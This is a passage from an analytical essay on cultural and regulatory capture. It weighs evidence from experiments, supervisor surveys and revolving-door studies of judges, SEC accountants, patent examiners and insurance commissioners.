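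The two teams disagree about what the failure means. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and that only two commercial banks took part. Cohn and colleagues replied, according to Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019), that banks with a history of misconduct had probably stayed away, whereas the bank in their own study had been in several high-profile legal disputes. They added that they had never meant to imply that all banks had a bad culture. A University of Zurich summary (2014) had said this at the time, although Cohn and colleagues blamed "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry" in the article itself.

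Selective participation is a reasonable objection, but the evidence for the original finding still comes mainly from one bank. About half of well-powered replications in the social and behavioural sciences succeed, so a failure here is not surprising. Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more?*, tested 415 financial professionals on a different task, in which telling the truth cost them money. As Collins notes, they found the opposite pattern, since the professionals were more honest when the instructions put the choice in a financial setting.

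The regulators in the table reported about as many wins as honest people would, whether or not they had been thinking about their work. This is mildly reassuring about their honesty, but it is weak evidence about capture, because a captured regulator can be perfectly honest. In the Middle East, a word puzzle also gave no sign that the questions about work had brought the regulators' profession to mind. A more suggestive result comes from 38 former bankers in the Asia Pacific sample of non-bankers, among whom those who answered questions about work reported more wins than the others. If former bankers keep some of the industry's norms, that would matter to an agency that hires them, but Rahwan and colleagues consider the sample far too small to support a conclusion.

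The coin experiments are weak evidence for cultural capture. They are also weak evidence against it because, as Collins says, answering a few questions about banking is very different from spending months among bankers.

### A course for judges

In 1976 Henry Manne, a leading figure in the early law-and-economics movement, began offering federal judges a free economics course at a beachside hotel, where they could bring their families. Corporations and conservative foundations paid for much of it. By 1990 forty percent of federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) used the course to study whether ideas can change the decisions of powerful officials.

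The course lasted three weeks at first and at least two later, with classes that could run from nine in the morning until ten at night. The lecturers included the Nobel laureates Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and teachers and judges called each other by their first names. Kwak's mechanisms of status and relationships could easily have influenced the judges in this setting, but so could the large amount of real teaching. Material self-interest was less likely to influence them because federal judges serve for life, though some hope for promotion to a higher court.

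Judges who chose to attend probably differed from those who never did, so Ash and colleagues compared attenders with one another. Their basic equation is

Y = (judge's usual tendency) + (effect of that court in that year) + γ·(1 if the judge has attended, otherwise 0) + chance,

where Y is an outcome such as a vote against a government agency, and γ is the effect of the course. The first term removes permanent differences between judges. The second removes anything that affected the whole court in a given year, and because courts generally assign cases to judges at random, colleagues in the same year face similar cases.

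Suppose that Judge Adams attends the course in 1980 and Judge Brown, on the same court, attends in 1984. Before 1980, both vote against agencies 40 percent of the time. From 1980 to 1983, Adams does so 55 percent of the time and Brown 42 percent. Brown's 2-point rise is an estimate of how much Adams's rate would have risen without the course. Subtracting it from Adams's 15-point rise gives an estimated effect of 13 points.

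The comparison is fair only if the year a judge attended was unrelated to how that judge's views would have changed without the course. Two facts make this plausible. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted judges in order of application and moved the rest to later sessions, so a judge who suddenly became interested in free markets could not be sure of getting in that year. Also, Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, but the party of the appointing president did not predict when a judge went. Older judges did tend to go earlier.

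### What changed after the course

Ash and colleagues first measured how close the language of the judges' opinions was to a list of terms typical of law and economics, such as "transaction costs" and "externalities", using software that scores how related words are in meaning. In the six years after the course, judges' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and by about half a standard deviation in the early period, when these ideas were newer. The opinions did not become more academic in general, and their use of statistical language, if anything, fell. The judges seem to have picked up the concepts of economics more than its methods.

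Appeals judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, which early law-and-economics scholars had often criticised. In a smaller set of cases that other researchers had coded by hand as liberal or conservative, conservative votes in economic cases rose by 30 points over the first six years, with no clear change in other cases. But that estimate comes from only 800 observations, and when Ash and colleagues included all years, it fell to 5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

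In the trial courts, judges who had taken the course became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The rise was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to the teaching, since Friedman liked to open his lectures by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

### What the design cannot rule out

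One weakness in the result on agencies is that, in three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already becoming more likely to rule against agencies in the three years before they attended. Some may have signed up because they were already turning against regulation. The earlier trend disappears under several reasonable changes to the method while the main effect remains, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude this explanation. The results on both language and agencies also hold only when each judge is given equal weight in each year, not when busy courts and years count for more.

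The design also can't measure long-run effects well, because the judges in the comparison group eventually take the course themselves. And it can't show how judges who never applied would have responded. An agency that made such a course compulsory might see a smaller effect, or even resentment.

Some of the larger claims have not lasted. In 2017 Ash and colleagues reported that a judge's attendance predicted decisions better than political party did, and that judges with trained colleagues began to use more economic language. The 2024 manuscript finds little evidence of this influence between colleagues. Ash and colleagues' 2022 abstract still listed more lenient antitrust decisions as a finding, but the later analysis had only about 100 antitrust cases and its estimates were mostly noisy. The published abstract still reports the findings on language, agencies and prison sentences.

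### Taught, persuaded or captured

If the course simply taught judges useful economics, their decisions should have improved. There is some evidence that they did. Ash and colleagues cite work by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economic training. They also cite a study by Shlomit Azgad-Tromer and Eric Talley, which found that utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course. But later judges did not cite the opinions of Manne's students any more often than before.

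Several judges described something closer to persuasion. Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought that the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". But he credited the course with leading him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Carter clearly did not identify with his teachers, so their arguments probably explain much of the course's influence on him. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice and no conservative, was also an enthusiastic student.

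But the judges did not hear both sides equally. George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, recalled that the liberal economists mostly covered topics where their politics made little difference. One of them might teach supply and demand, while more conservative colleagues explained what was wrong with antitrust law. A judge could weigh every argument carefully and still end up with a slanted view, because someone else had chosen which arguments to present.

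The donors had their own reasons for paying. Manne said he once wrote to eleven major corporations, stressing antitrust, and that ten of them gave $10,000 each within weeks. The Washington Post reported in 1980 that some of the program's 105 corporate contributors almost always had a case before a federal judge somewhere. This is partial evidence of the "intent and action" that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. It is harder to say whether the rulings moved away from the public interest, because that depends on whether the agencies had been overreaching. Longer prison sentences also had no obvious benefit for the companies.

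The judges seem to have been persuaded by a one-sided course, with the donors' funding determining which side they heard. They came away framing cases in terms of costs, even criminal cases. It is unclear how much the teachers' fame and company added. The organisers kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events, and Republican appointees who took the course were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Separating the effect of the arguments from that of the people would require a second course with the same readings, taught by unknown lecturers in a less appealing location.

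### From judges to regulators

Legal duties and the scrutiny of colleagues do not always seem to protect officials from such influences. Appeals judges sit in panels of three, must follow precedent and usually publish their reasons, yet two weeks of teaching at seminars appears to have changed their votes. Anthony Alaimo, a trial judge who attended, said the seminars mattered most where the evidence could support either result.

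Bank supervisors often work in areas like that, and they publish much less than judges, so outsiders have fewer chances to notice if their judgement drifts. This is a reason to expect a larger effect among supervisors. But they also see a bank's own records, specialise for years and may have colleagues who review their conclusions, so they may resist a borrowed idea more than a generalist judge would. The experiments give good reason to think that group loyalty, status and one-sided teaching can influence people, including some professionals. They don't show how large the effect is among regulators, because none of them measured how a regulator treated a firm she knew.

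## What surveys of supervisors and inspectors show

Another way to look for cultural capture is to ask regulators how close they feel to the industry and check whether those who feel closest do their jobs differently. Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried this with Dutch financial supervisors in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*. About half of the country's supervisors had come from the financial industry, so there were many to compare with the rest.

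Veltrop and de Haan sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who supervised financial firms at the two Dutch agencies. De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank, monitors the health of banks, insurers and pension funds, while the Autoriteit Financiële Markten monitors how firms conduct their business. The analysis covers 254 supervisors, but the researchers give no response rate, so the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Both researchers had positions at the central bank, which may have made some colleagues answer cautiously despite the anonymity.

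### Measuring identification

Social identification is the degree to which a person counts a group as part of who they are. To measure it, Veltrop and de Haan adapted six statements that other researchers had used to study alumni's attachment to their college. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another was that the supervisor usually says "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. Supervisors rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

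The average score was 3.22, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical supervisor leaned towards disagreeing. A similar set of four statements, including "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am", measured professional identification, meaning attachment to the job of supervisor. The average score for that set was 4.47.

These statements measure whether supervisors feel they belong with the banks, but not whether they share the banks' beliefs. A supervisor might never say "we" about the banks and still accept their entire view of which risks matter. The scale therefore covers identity, the first of Kwak's mechanisms, but not status or relationships, and it can't show whether anyone is cognitively captured.

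Some people also attach themselves to whatever group is nearby, like the "groupy" participants in the laboratory experiments. Veltrop and de Haan describe the profession and the industry as rival groups, but supervisors who identified with one tended to identify with the other (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). To account for this general tendency to identify with groups, they adjusted their results for how strongly each supervisor identified with their own agency. They also checked that the two sets of statements measured different things, and a statistical model that treated them separately fitted the answers much better than one that merged them.

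### From the bank to the agency

Veltrop and de Haan tested the hypothesis that more years in the industry make a supervisor identify with it more, which in turn makes her worse at her job.

The data supported the first link: supervisors who had worked in the industry longer before joining their agency identified with the industry more (beta = 0.18). They had spent an average of 4.9 years there. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Supervisors with one standard deviation more industry experience, about 6.4 years, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on identification.

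For the second link, supervisors rated their own performance on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties", answering as they thought their boss would. Those who identified more with the industry rated themselves lower. The coefficient is 0.18 in the paper's text but −0.17 in its results table.

Multiplying the links gives the indirect effect of industry experience on performance, 0.18 × (−0.17), or about −0.03. Veltrop and de Haan recalculated this effect on 5,000 random resamples of their data and report a 95 percent interval of −0.07 to −0.02, though the upper end is −0.01 in their table. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

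They then asked whether a strong professional identity weakens the chain. Leaving out the terms that don't matter here, their equation is

performance = −0.20·S + 0.27·P + 0.17·S·P,

where S is identification with the sector and P is identification with the profession, both in standard deviations from the average. For a supervisor with a weak professional identity (P = −1), each extra unit of S changes performance by −0.20 − 0.17 = −0.37. For one with a strong professional identity (P = 1), the change is −0.20 + 0.17 = −0.03. Multiplying each by 0.18 gives an indirect effect of about −0.07 for the weakly attached supervisor and −0.01 for the strongly attached one. Only the −0.07 is distinguishable from zero.

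### How small the effect is

The last column of this table converts the results into points on the survey's seven-point scales.

| What changes | Standard deviations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with the sector, for 6.4 more years in the industry | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Performance, for one standard deviation more identification | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Performance, for 6.4 more years in the industry, through identification | −0.03 | −0.02 |
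| The same, with weak professional identification | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| The same, with strong professional identification | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Suppose two supervisors are alike except that one spent six more years at a bank. The survey predicts that her performance rating will be 0.02 points lower because she identifies more with the industry, perhaps 6.04 where her colleague has 6.06. Twenty extra years would lower it by only about 0.07 through the same route. The link between experience and identification is also loose. In a randomly chosen pair of supervisors, the one with more years in the industry would identify with it more only about 55 times in 100, assuming bell-shaped scores.

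Experience in the industry had no statistically significant overall relation to performance (a correlation of −0.10), so the survey gives no reason to think that former bankers are much worse at the job. The true effect could still be larger than the survey suggests. The average effect could be small even if the industry had won over a few people completely, and the performance ratings had little room to vary because they averaged 6.06 out of 7.

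The second link also depends heavily on which supervisors one compares. Across the whole sample, the correlation between identifying with the sector and performance was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The clear negative result appears among supervisors who are equally attached to their profession. By my reading of the published correlations, adjusting for that attachment alone changes the correlation from −0.05 to about −0.16.

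The two attachments usually occur together and seem to have opposite effects, so they nearly cancel out. The adjusted figure estimates what would happen if a supervisor cared less about the banks and just as much about her job. An agency gets both attachments when it hires someone, so the figure near zero may be the better guide for hiring.

### Performance and leniency

A bigger problem is that a good performance rating doesn't rule out capture. A supervisor who has fully adopted the banks' view may think she is doing excellent work, and a boss who shares that view will agree. A low rating might only mean that she hands in her reports late. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from the industry are more lenient, but their questionnaire did not measure leniency. Their performance measure also correlated at only 0.17 with supervisors' formal yearly evaluations, which several people declined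 to disclose.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because each supervisor answered the survey only once. A supervisor's years at a bank came before her current rating, but her feelings about the industry may not have. Someone struggling at the agency might start to feel more like a banker. People's moods and response habits can also create correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. Veltrop and de Haan reply that such habits can't produce the pattern they found for professional identity, where one attachment changes the effect of another. That is a fair defence of that result, but it doesn't apply to the simpler link between identification and performance.

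They also ran an analysis that assumes years in the industry affect performance only through identification. That assumption is hard to accept, since someone who has worked in a bank for ten years has presumably also learned about banking.

A later study by Veltrop and colleagues (probably *Supervising Your In-Group?*, listed on Dennis Veltrop's University of Groningen page) addresses the most serious of these weaknesses by examining leniency itself. It combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch financial agencies. The study found that identifying with the sector led to more lenient supervision. It also found that industry experience indirectly fostered leniency, and that this indirect effect was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity. These findings make the 2014 result more believable, but they are not independent confirmation because they come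 from the same country and partly from the same research group.

### Nursing home inspectors in Australia

In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) compared the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors with how they enforced the rules. They found that capture involved three empirically distinct attitudes. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and some were not tough about enforcement. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others. For example, she might think of herself as an outsider and believe in strict enforcement but still feel sorry for a home that can't find enough night staff.

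Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But a past job in the industry did not predict identification or sympathy with it, while hoping for a future job there did.

This clashes with the Dutch finding that experience in the industry predicts identification with it, possibly because Veltrop and de Haan did not ask about career plans. A supervisor with ten years in banking can probably get a job there more easily than a colleague who has never worked in it, so some of the apparent effect of experience may come from hopes of returning. In that case, material self-interest would explain part of what looks like cultural capture. Identification could also shape career plans, since people who already feel at home in an industry are more likely to want a job in it.

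The industries also differ. Kwak argues that an industry's status makes cultural capture stronger, and nursing homes have little status. The Australian result on identification fits that view, but two studies with different questions can't establish it.

Captured attitudes and career variables explained little of how tough inspectors were in practice, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the theory. If this finding holds generally, an agency could be full of people who say "we" about the industry and still enforce the rules properly. The later Dutch study suggests the opposite. The results may differ because nursing home standards left inspectors less room for judgement than bank supervisors have.

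Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait people acquire from their careers. They therefore thought it was a mistake to restrict hiring between agency and industry. Their data support this view fairly well, but it is harder to apply to finance if Veltrop and colleagues are right about leniency.

### Professional identity on the docks

Evidence from actual inspections suggests that professional identity can protect against bias. Park, Lee and Hahl (2025), in *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, studied a private company that inspects ships and cargo in port. The data cover 86 inspectors and 24,650 inspections of 462 vessels, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Regulatory Firms Sometimes Underperform?* The inspectors were all nationals of the same country, and on average they inspected domestic clients less rigorously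 than foreign ones, but those with a strong sense of professionalism treated both alike.

The researchers measured rigour by the length of an inspection, which leaves room for other explanations. For instance, a shared language might make an inspection quicker without making it worse. But after a large maritime accident the pattern reversed, and inspectors became stricter with domestic clients than with foreign ones. A sudden loss of trust can explain that reversal, which a shared language can't easily do. The less professional inspectors drove this change too.

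Sharing a nationality with a client is different from having worked in its industry, and this study covered one company in one region. Still, Park and colleagues and both Dutch studies found weaker bias among people with a strong professional identity, which is the most consistent result in this research. It may not hold for every kind of professional pride. Sah argues that a high sense of professionalism can increase bias, in work that Cambridge Judge Business School describes in *dark side to professionalism*.

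### Whether loyalties fade

Veltrop and de Haan also concluded that supervisors' identification with the industry does not fade with time at the agency, so they argued that cooling-off periods and staff rotation would do little good. In their table, supervisors with longer service identified slightly more with the industry (beta = 0.14), although they wrote that length of service had no effect.

This is weak evidence about recruits from industry. Veltrop and de Haan compared different people at a single point in time, and they pooled former bankers with supervisors who had never worked in a bank. Former bankers could have been losing their attachment while career officials were gaining one through daily contact, and the average would have hidden both changes. Loyalty to a firm may also change differently from loyalty to an industry. According to the McCombs School of Business's *When Regulators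 Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, favouritism toward a former employer fades over time.

An agency can also become softer without any of its inspectors changing, if the tougher ones leave sooner. Makkai and Braithwaite found that tougher inspectors were more likely to quit. Suppose an office starts with 50 tough and 50 soft inspectors, and each year loses 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the soft ones. If it always replaces them with equal numbers of each, it will eventually have about 33 tough inspectors and 67 soft ones. A similar process could explain the Dutch figure for length of service, if the supervisors who felt least attached to the industry tended to leave first.

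### What insiders say about influence

Interviews give a more reassuring picture. For the CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (2016), consultants interviewed 73 people in North America, Britain and Asia, 51 from financial firms and 22 from the regulatory side. Only one of them believed that the industry could capture its regulators, and nobody could fully describe a deliberate attempt to do so. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, suspected that the interviewees had not been completely candid. Even candid answers would reveal little about cultural capture, because officials can be captured and still answer sincerely.

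The interviewers also asked whether seniority, relationships or friendships were most useful for influencing regulators. People in every region overwhelmingly chose relationships. Good arguments were not among the options, although many interviewees mentioned them. Most of the regulators did not answer the question, but one American regulator said that friends sometimes got replies and meetings they would not otherwise have had.

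## What career and decision records show about the revolving door

Unlike surveys and interviews, records of votes, inspections and approvals do not depend on officials' candour. Researchers who also know where each official worked before and after government can check whether those with industry ties made different decisions.

Two rival hypotheses predict what career and decision records should show. According to the leniency hypothesis, officials with ties to an industry go easy on it, out of loyalty to old colleagues or to please a future employer. Sally McCarty, a former insurance commissioner, said many commissioners treated the post as "an audition for a better-paying job". According to the skill hypothesis, people who know an industry are better at finding its problems, and officials who want to work there have a reason to be tough, because employers like to hire people who have proved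 their ability. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) describes much the same split. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) criticizes both camps for treating the revolving door as a single practice.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* found that 24 of the 50 state insurance commissioners in office around 2015 went straight into the insurance industry. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed blood and cancer drugs for the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. Companies could have been rewarding lenient officials or hiring capable ones, and these counts can't distinguish between the two.

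### Which way through the door

To test the hypotheses, researchers need to link each decision to the official who made it and compare decisions on similar cases, since an official who approves nearly everything may just be assigned easy cases. They also need to separate the effects of coming from industry from the effects of leaving for it, which is difficult because many officials do both.

Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, collected the careers of the 271 American insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 34 percent had worked in insurance before taking office, 37 percent did so afterwards, and 16 percent did both. Out of every 100 commissioners, that makes:

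| | Later worked in insurance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Came from insurance | 16 | 18 |
| Did not | 21 | 45 |

Commissioners who came from the industry were therefore more likely to work there after leaving office (16 of 34, or 47 percent) than the others (21 of 66, or 32 percent). As with the Dutch supervisors, hopes of going back could explain any leniency among former insiders. A cleaner test of cultural capture would compare the 18 who came from the industry and did not return with the 45 who had no industry ties. The data would allow a rough version of this test, though some of these commissioners were still in office and may have joined the industry since. Tenekedjieva's analysis adjusts for a commissioner's earlier work in insurance but doesn't report what difference it made, so its findings concern only where commissioners went afterward.

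### Former broadcasters at the communications regulator

The oldest evidence on regulators who come from industry concerns the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. Emery and Faccio point out in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that this evidence conflicts. Gormley (1979) found that commissioners who had come from the broadcasting industry were more likely to decide in its favour, while Cohen (1986) found that an industry background did little to explain how commissioners voted. Cohen also found that commissioners who later joined the industry shifted their votes toward it in their final year, according to a summary in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014).

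A commissioner looking for a job is likely to change how they vote in their final year, whereas a view of the world picked up in broadcasting should affect votes from the start. But the commission had only seven seats in those years, so both findings depend on a small number of careers. A president who wants to please broadcasters may also appoint one of them to the commission, and that commissioner's votes will then reflect the president's politics as well as the commissioner's past.

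Popiel (2020), as summarised by the journalism site NewsLab, examined 7,530 speeches and statements by commissioners from 1994 to 2017. Commissioners with industry ties before or after their time in office emphasised different topics from the rest. Studying topics tests framing more directly than counting votes would, because a commissioner who often talks about investment and rarely about prices has already taken a view of what the problem is. But choosing a topic isn't the same as making a decision in anyone's favour, and a commissioner's political party could influence both the choice of topic and the career.

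### Accountants who review their old firm's clients

The most informative recent evidence on regulators hired from industry comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates U.S. securities markets. Its staff accountants review companies' financial statements and write to a company when something looks wrong. Most of them used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies. An accountant who came from Deloitte therefore sometimes reviews statements that Deloitte has already approved. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) draws on the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews.

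When a reviewer finds no errors, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer was lenient or the statement was sound. Kubic and colleagues avoided this problem by studying statements that the company later had to correct, so each was known to contain an error. According to the McCombs School of Business's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, review teams with no link to the company's auditor caught the error 32 percent of the time. Teams that included a former employee of that auditor caught it only 16 to 19 percent of the time, depending on team size, a difference of 13 to 16 percentage points. The researchers' 2024 summary gives a smaller difference, with connected teams about 30 percent less likely to catch the error, which would mean a rate of roughly 22 percent instead of 32. Either difference is much larger than the effect of industry experience in the Dutch survey of supervisors.

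Connected reviewers were less likely to ask about the part of the statements that later proved wrong, and when they did ask, the company was less likely to correct it. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC, and weaker among reviewers who had worked elsewhere for longer between leaving public accounting and joining the agency.

Toynbee suspects that the bias is subconscious. One of the researchers, writing for the McCombs School of Business, adds that it appears even when the reviewer has no personal stake, no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the firm. This may be right, but the published comparisons don't establish it. A former Deloitte accountant might hope to return to the firm and would probably have given up that plan after ten years at the SEC, so ambition could fade over the same period as loyalty. It would help to know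 whether reviewers who never went back to a big accounting firm were just as lenient.

A third explanation is that someone who learned to audit at Deloitte may overlook the same things that Deloitte's auditors overlook. This would be cognitive capture in a literal sense. It requires neither loyalty nor ambition, so it could happen even to a reviewer who left the firm on bad terms. It explains the missing questions better than it explains the weak follow-up.

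SEC managers do not seem to have steered particular cases toward or away from connected reviewers after the reviewers' first year, which makes selective assignment less likely as an innocent explanation. Reviewers had a 3 percent chance of getting a client of their former employer in their first year and a 25 percent chance by their second, the same chance a random draw among four auditors of equal size would give.

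This comparison measures reviewers' attachment to a former employer, so it can't detect a bias toward the industry as a whole. About 76 percent of the reviewers had a Big Four connection, so the "unconnected" reviewer of a Deloitte client was often someone from KPMG or EY. If working at any of these firms made people too trusting of auditors in general, it would lower both groups' catch rates and leave no gap between them.

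### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) is the most detailed study of regulators who leave for private-sector jobs. It covers examiners at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many join the agency straight from university and leave within a few years for law firms that file patent applications, where the pay is much higher. The cover sheet on the agency's letters names the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who the other is. Supervisors are supposed to check junior examiners' decisions but mostly sign them without checking.

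Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The agency assigns applications roughly at random among examiners who specialise in the same technology, so an examiner can't easily choose to handle a favourite firm's good applications. The researchers also compared each examiner's decisions on one firm's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications, and each firm's results under one examiner with its results under others. These comparisons control for examiners who are generous to everyone and firms that always file strong applications.

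Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for law firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent. Examiners also favoured other law firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points in the most demanding version of the analysis. Tabakovic and Wollmann treat these nearby firms as places where the examiners might also have hoped to work.

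Later patents cited these firms' patents 21 to 27 percent less often than others, which suggests that the firms' patents were less useful. This is evidence against the idea that examiners favoured the firms because they knew their applications were good. Examiners also favoured their future employers more in years when firms were hiring, which the quality of the applications doesn't obviously explain. Law firms hired three times as many examiners in a strong year such as 2005 as in a weak one such as 2009.

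Another test used the location of examiners' universities, because examiners often took jobs near them. Examiners who eventually left for a law firm had granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Those who stayed at the agency showed no such pattern, so fondness for the area probably does not explain it.

The main weakness, which Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge, is that the records can't show what the examiners were thinking. A tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same numbers as a deliberate trade. Patent decisions are also unusual because a bad one rarely causes a visible disaster. An official who worries about being blamed for a collapsed bank may be more careful about doing favours.

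### Insurance commissioners who join insurers

An insurance commissioner does risk that kind of blame. If an insurer fails, customers may wait for their money and other insurers have to cover part of the loss. Commissioners also have wide discretion. They are supposed to order a financial examination of each insurer at least every five years, but they can order one sooner, and they decide what to do about the results. Insurers dislike these examinations, which last eight months on average and can cost them millions of dollars.

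Tenekedjieva found that commissioners who later worked in insurance carried out about 9 percent fewer examinations a year than other commissioners in the same state, after allowing for national trends. They were also about 14 percent less likely to order an early examination, and they reacted less when an insurer's capital fell. This is evidence against the skill hypothesis, which could explain fewer examinations if these commissioners were better at choosing whom to examine. Their examinations were also 7 percent less likely to force an insurer to correct its accounts, though that estimate is only weakly significant. The gap was larger for big insurers, which are the most likely to hire a former commissioner.

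In their second-to-last year in office, regulators who later worked for insurers began examining companies as often as their colleagues did, but no more strictly than before. Tenekedjieva suggests that they used these visits to introduce themselves to possible employers. These regulators did become stricter after states tightened the rules on which jobs they could take after leaving, which points to incentives and not just to more lenient people taking the post.

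Governors appoint most commissioners, and a governor who wants lighter regulation may choose someone friendly to the industry and also tell her to examine less. Differences in leniency may therefore reflect the governor's wishes as well as the commissioner's. Comparing commissioners within a state does not remove this problem, because governors change too. The estimate that leniency makes consumers overpay by up to $27 billion a year is even less certain. It comes largely from a fall in insurers' sales after they correct their accounts, but customers who leave one insurer will often buy from another, so the fall in sales does not measure how much consumers save.

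Grace and Phillips (2007) studied car insurance prices between 1985 and 2002. They found that commissioners who later joined the industry "appear mildly lenient" when setting rates, as quoted by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project. The effect was largest among commissioners who later sought higher political office, and Grace and Phillips thought these commissioners were hoping for campaign support. A study that tracks only moves into industry jobs would miss this form of material capture.

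### Officials who were tough before they left

Other records suggest that employers prefer strict officials. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, the lawyers who later joined private firms had pursued their cases more aggressively than those who did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that this result does not show how lawyers treated particular defendants. The average could hide a lawyer who was tough in general but went easy on one company. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

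Both hypotheses can be true of the same people. Kempf (2020) studied credit rating analysts, who work for private companies, and found that those who later moved to the firms they had rated, or to similar ones, were more accurate than their colleagues overall but rated their own future employers more generously.

Lucca and colleagues tried to test the hypotheses on bank regulators without records of individual decisions, using about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators over 25 years. They reasoned that if banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict. They found that more left at such times, and that even more joined the agencies. They connect this to "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge. On this account, officials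 may be tempted to make rules more complex than necessary, which would harm the public in a different way from leniency.

This is weak evidence against leniency, and Lucca and colleagues call their own test somewhat naive. Banks in trouble with regulators need people who understand the rules, so they may hire more former regulators in strict years. Those they hire could still be the most lenient. The sample also includes anyone who had worked at the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who never supervise a bank.

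Some studies look at what happens after a company hires a former regulator. Shive and Forster (2017) studied 994 publicly traded financial firms, 31 percent of which had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. Firms took less risk after making such a hire, which suggests they wanted expertise. But a firm that has already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator to help. Tenekedjieva also cites an earlier version of Emery and Faccio's study, in which companies that hired federal regulators received lighter fines even though they committed more wrongdoing. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023) reports that companies represented by former SEC lawyers negotiated with the agency for longer, over more letters and rounds, than similar companies with other lawyers. All three findings are about what former officials are worth to their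 new employers, and we learn little from them about how those officials behaved in government.

### Why belief rarely shows up in these records

The patent study contains a small model that makes the difficulty clear. In simplified form, it is

y = θ·x + η + ε,

where y is how generous an examiner is to a firm and x is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms together are the protection she honestly believes the firm should have. The difference between them is that η may be connected with her wish to work there, while ε is not. Capture, in this model, means that θ is greater than zero, so that wanting the job makes her more generous.

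An examiner who has absorbed the law firms' idea of what deserves a patent would be generous because of η or ε, even if θ were zero, so the model doesn't count her as captured. Tabakovic and Wollmann reasonably set it up this way to isolate the effect of job prospects. They looked for things that change how much an examiner wants or expects a job but should not change her opinion of the firm, such as the location of her university and the state of the job market. The better these isolate the effect of job prospects, the less the result depends on what examiners believe.

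Suppose an examiner's grant rate for one firm is 8 percentage points higher than for its rivals in years when the firm is hiring, and 3 points higher in other years. The job market explains the 5-point difference. The remaining 3 points could come from sincere belief or from the hope of a job when the firm is hiring again.

For the same reason, officials' favour towards firms that never hire them is weaker evidence of a shared outlook than it seems. Patent examiners favoured firms near their future employers, but they might have applied to those firms too. The evidence would be much stronger if the officials could not have expected jobs at the firms they favoured. The federal judges who took the economics course are the closest to such a case.

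In the patent data, examiners who later joined law firms had grant rates about 4.5 percentage points higher for all applicants, including firms with no connection to their later careers. This might reflect belief, since people who think well of patents may both grant more of them and enjoy working for those who apply. The examiners might equally have been trying to stay employable at every firm in the country, and Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to interpret the result as capture.

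Researchers could use the SEC records to test more precisely for a shared outlook. They could check whether former Deloitte accountants miss the kinds of error that Deloitte's auditors tend to miss, even when they review a company that KPMG audited. Neither loyalty to Deloitte nor hope of a job there would explain that pattern.

### Entry and exit compared

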